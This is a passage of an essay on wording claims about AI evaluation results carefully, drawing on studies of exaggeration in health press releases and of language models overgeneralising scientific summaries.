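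An author who calls a result "human-level" should specify which humans. To justify the term, the author needs a suitable group of people who took the same test under comparable conditions. In *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) argue, partly from a human evaluation of ten benchmarks, that such tests often lack answer keys validated by people, ignore how much people differ, and use unrealistically simple tasks. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) find that the human comparisons behind "super-human" claims are not rigorous or well documented enough. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications and resources they had, and how their test differed from the model's. An author could cover most of these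 details by writing "scored as high as the average of 30 chemistry PhD students on the same questions, without web access".

"Current models" is accurate only if the author tested several of the best models available, from more than one developer, and only until better ones come out. "The four highest-scoring models available in November 2026" is safer because the date keeps it accurate after that. *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims* recommends treating an expired result as "uncertain, not disproved", which is a sensible way to cite old failures until somebody reruns the test.

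### Limits that belong in the title, abstract or chart

A limitation belongs next to the headline if it would change how a reader understands the headline. For example, the headline should mention that Model A was given answer options, because its score might be several points lower without them. The make of computer that ran the test can probably go in the methods section. *The Illusion of Thinking*, Apple's paper on puzzles, could have had a subtitle saying that the models worked without tools.

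Abstracts often omit such details. Among papers on models with a reasoning mode, Gringras and Salahshoor found that 21.2% of the full texts they could check stated whether the mode was on, but only 2.2% of abstracts did. They also found that the odds that an abstract drew its conclusion about "AI" in general rose by about 23% with each year of publication.

Abstracts may also be more confident than the papers they summarise. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used a language model to rate about 14,000 articles from eight journals on how strongly they stated their main result. In six of the journals, the claims were weakest on average in the discussion section and stronger in the abstract and conclusions. In the humanities and social science journals, the claims were similar in strength across sections. All the journals came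 from one publisher, and Thelwall did not check the ratings against human judgement because the study was about how language models read such claims.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, asks authors to state their claims in the abstract or introduction, together with important assumptions and limitations (author checklist, reproduced in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Diffusion Models*, 2026). Allowing the introduction as an alternative weakens the rule, because people who read only the abstract will miss a limitation that appears only in the introduction.

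Charts need the same care because people copy them without their captions. If one bar shows a model's best of four attempts and the next shows a single attempt, the labels under the bars should include this. The test date and error bars should also be in the image.

### Whether qualifications reach readers

The best evidence on this comes from health research. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading UK universities issued in 2011, and 668 news stories, with the original papers. It counted statements as exaggerated if they went further than the paper did, for example by saying that wine causes stress when the paper reported only a correlation.

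| Type of exaggeration | Press releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice to readers | 40% | 58% | 17% |
| Cause inferred from a correlation | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Conclusion about humans from animals, cells or simulations | 36% | 86% | 10% |

Much of the exaggeration in the news was therefore already in the universities' press releases. The study is observational, so it can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news, but journalists do work from press releases. The true rates of exaggeration are probably higher, since some of the papers would have overstated their own results.

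Releases that overstated a cause were not clearly more likely to get news coverage. Of those releases, 57% got coverage, compared with 50% of the others. The 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points lower to 22 higher, so the study doesn't rule out a useful advantage.

Adams and colleagues then tested different wording in a randomised trial of 312 health press releases, which nine UK press offices sent them before publication. They randomly assigned each release to one of four groups. For the first group, they suggested matching the headline and main claim to the evidence, with "may" for correlations and direct statements for experiments. For the second, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and a control group got only an irrelevant change of synonym. The press offices could refuse any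 suggestion. The researchers then examined 2,257 news items.

The effects were small when the groups were compared as randomly assigned. News headlines matched the evidence 56% of the time with the suggested wording and 52% without it, a statistically significant difference. Adding a sentence on cause and effect to the press release made no significant difference. Such statements appeared in 15% of news items with the added sentence and 10% without it. One reason for the small effects is that many press offices had already started to write more cautiously, so the two groups had similar releases.

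The differences were much larger when Adams and colleagues compared releases by what they finally contained. For studies that had found only a correlation, 64% of news stories made a cautious main claim if the release did, compared with 34% if it didn't. A separate statement about cause and effect appeared in 20% of news stories when the release had one, and in almost none when it didn't. These comparisons are no longer randomised, and careful press offices may differ in other ways. Still, they suggest that a limit is more likely to be reported if it is part of the main claim than if it is in a separate statement.

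Neither kind of comparison showed that caution reduced coverage. In the randomised comparison, 55% of releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate claims.

Language models now summarise many papers, and their summaries can omit limits stated in the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They called a conclusion generalised if it made an unquantified statement about a whole category, put a past result in the present tense, or recommended an action. One paper reported that either of two once-weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option"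 for such patients.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20% had a generalised conclusion, compared with 46% to 93% of the summaries of them by ChatGPT-4o, LLaMA 3.3 70B and DeepSeek, depending on the model and prompt. Summaries by the Claude models did not differ significantly from the originals. For full medical articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in those by human experts. Most of the models generalised more when told to avoid inaccuracies.

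This standard is strict because it counts changing "was" to "is" as broadening a claim, even when the evidence would justify the broader claim. The newest models in the study date from early 2025, so the percentages may not apply to models from late 2026. Some evidence suggests that the problem persisted in later models. *Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* reports that GPT-5 frequently overstated the strength of evidence. In one case it acknowledged that no randomised trials of an operation existed, but still answered that the operation worked. Spitale and Germani (2026), in *The 42 problem in AI-assisted research*, propose that AI literature tools report how much a summary has left out and whether readers can recover it.

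None of these studies tested claims about AI systems. A company launching a product may have more to gain from exaggerating than a university press office does, and technology reporters may treat caveats differently from health reporters.

### Do caveats bury the message?

Authors who worry that a qualified claim is too long or too timid to be noticed are partly right, because some hedges weaken a message without informing anyone. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people and two language models to rate differently worded findings from psychology and medicine. Findings with "might" or "the study suggests" seemed slightly less credible than plain present-tense statements such as "statins reduce the risk". Past-tense statements seemed more credible, but by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

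When the researchers asked people which wording was best for reporting a treatment that had worked in a study, 64% chose "this study suggests", 16% chose the past tense and 6% chose the plain present tense. Many disliked "might", and one remarked that nobody needs a study to know that something might work. Some thought the past tense made a result sound as if it applied only to the people in the study.

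These findings are a reason to state specific limits rather than hedge in general terms. "Model A might be able to answer graduate science questions" is weak because it would be true of almost any model. "Model A answered 83 of 100 questions" is both cautious and definite, and an author who wants to go beyond the test can add a second sentence stating how far.

When an author puts ten limitations under a headline, readers have to work out which of them affects it. It is better to keep the one or two that would change the headline's meaning and move the others to the body of the report. Often the headline's own wording can state the limit. In "Model A picked the right answer to 83 of 100 graduate science questions", the word "picked" indicates that the test was multiple-choice.
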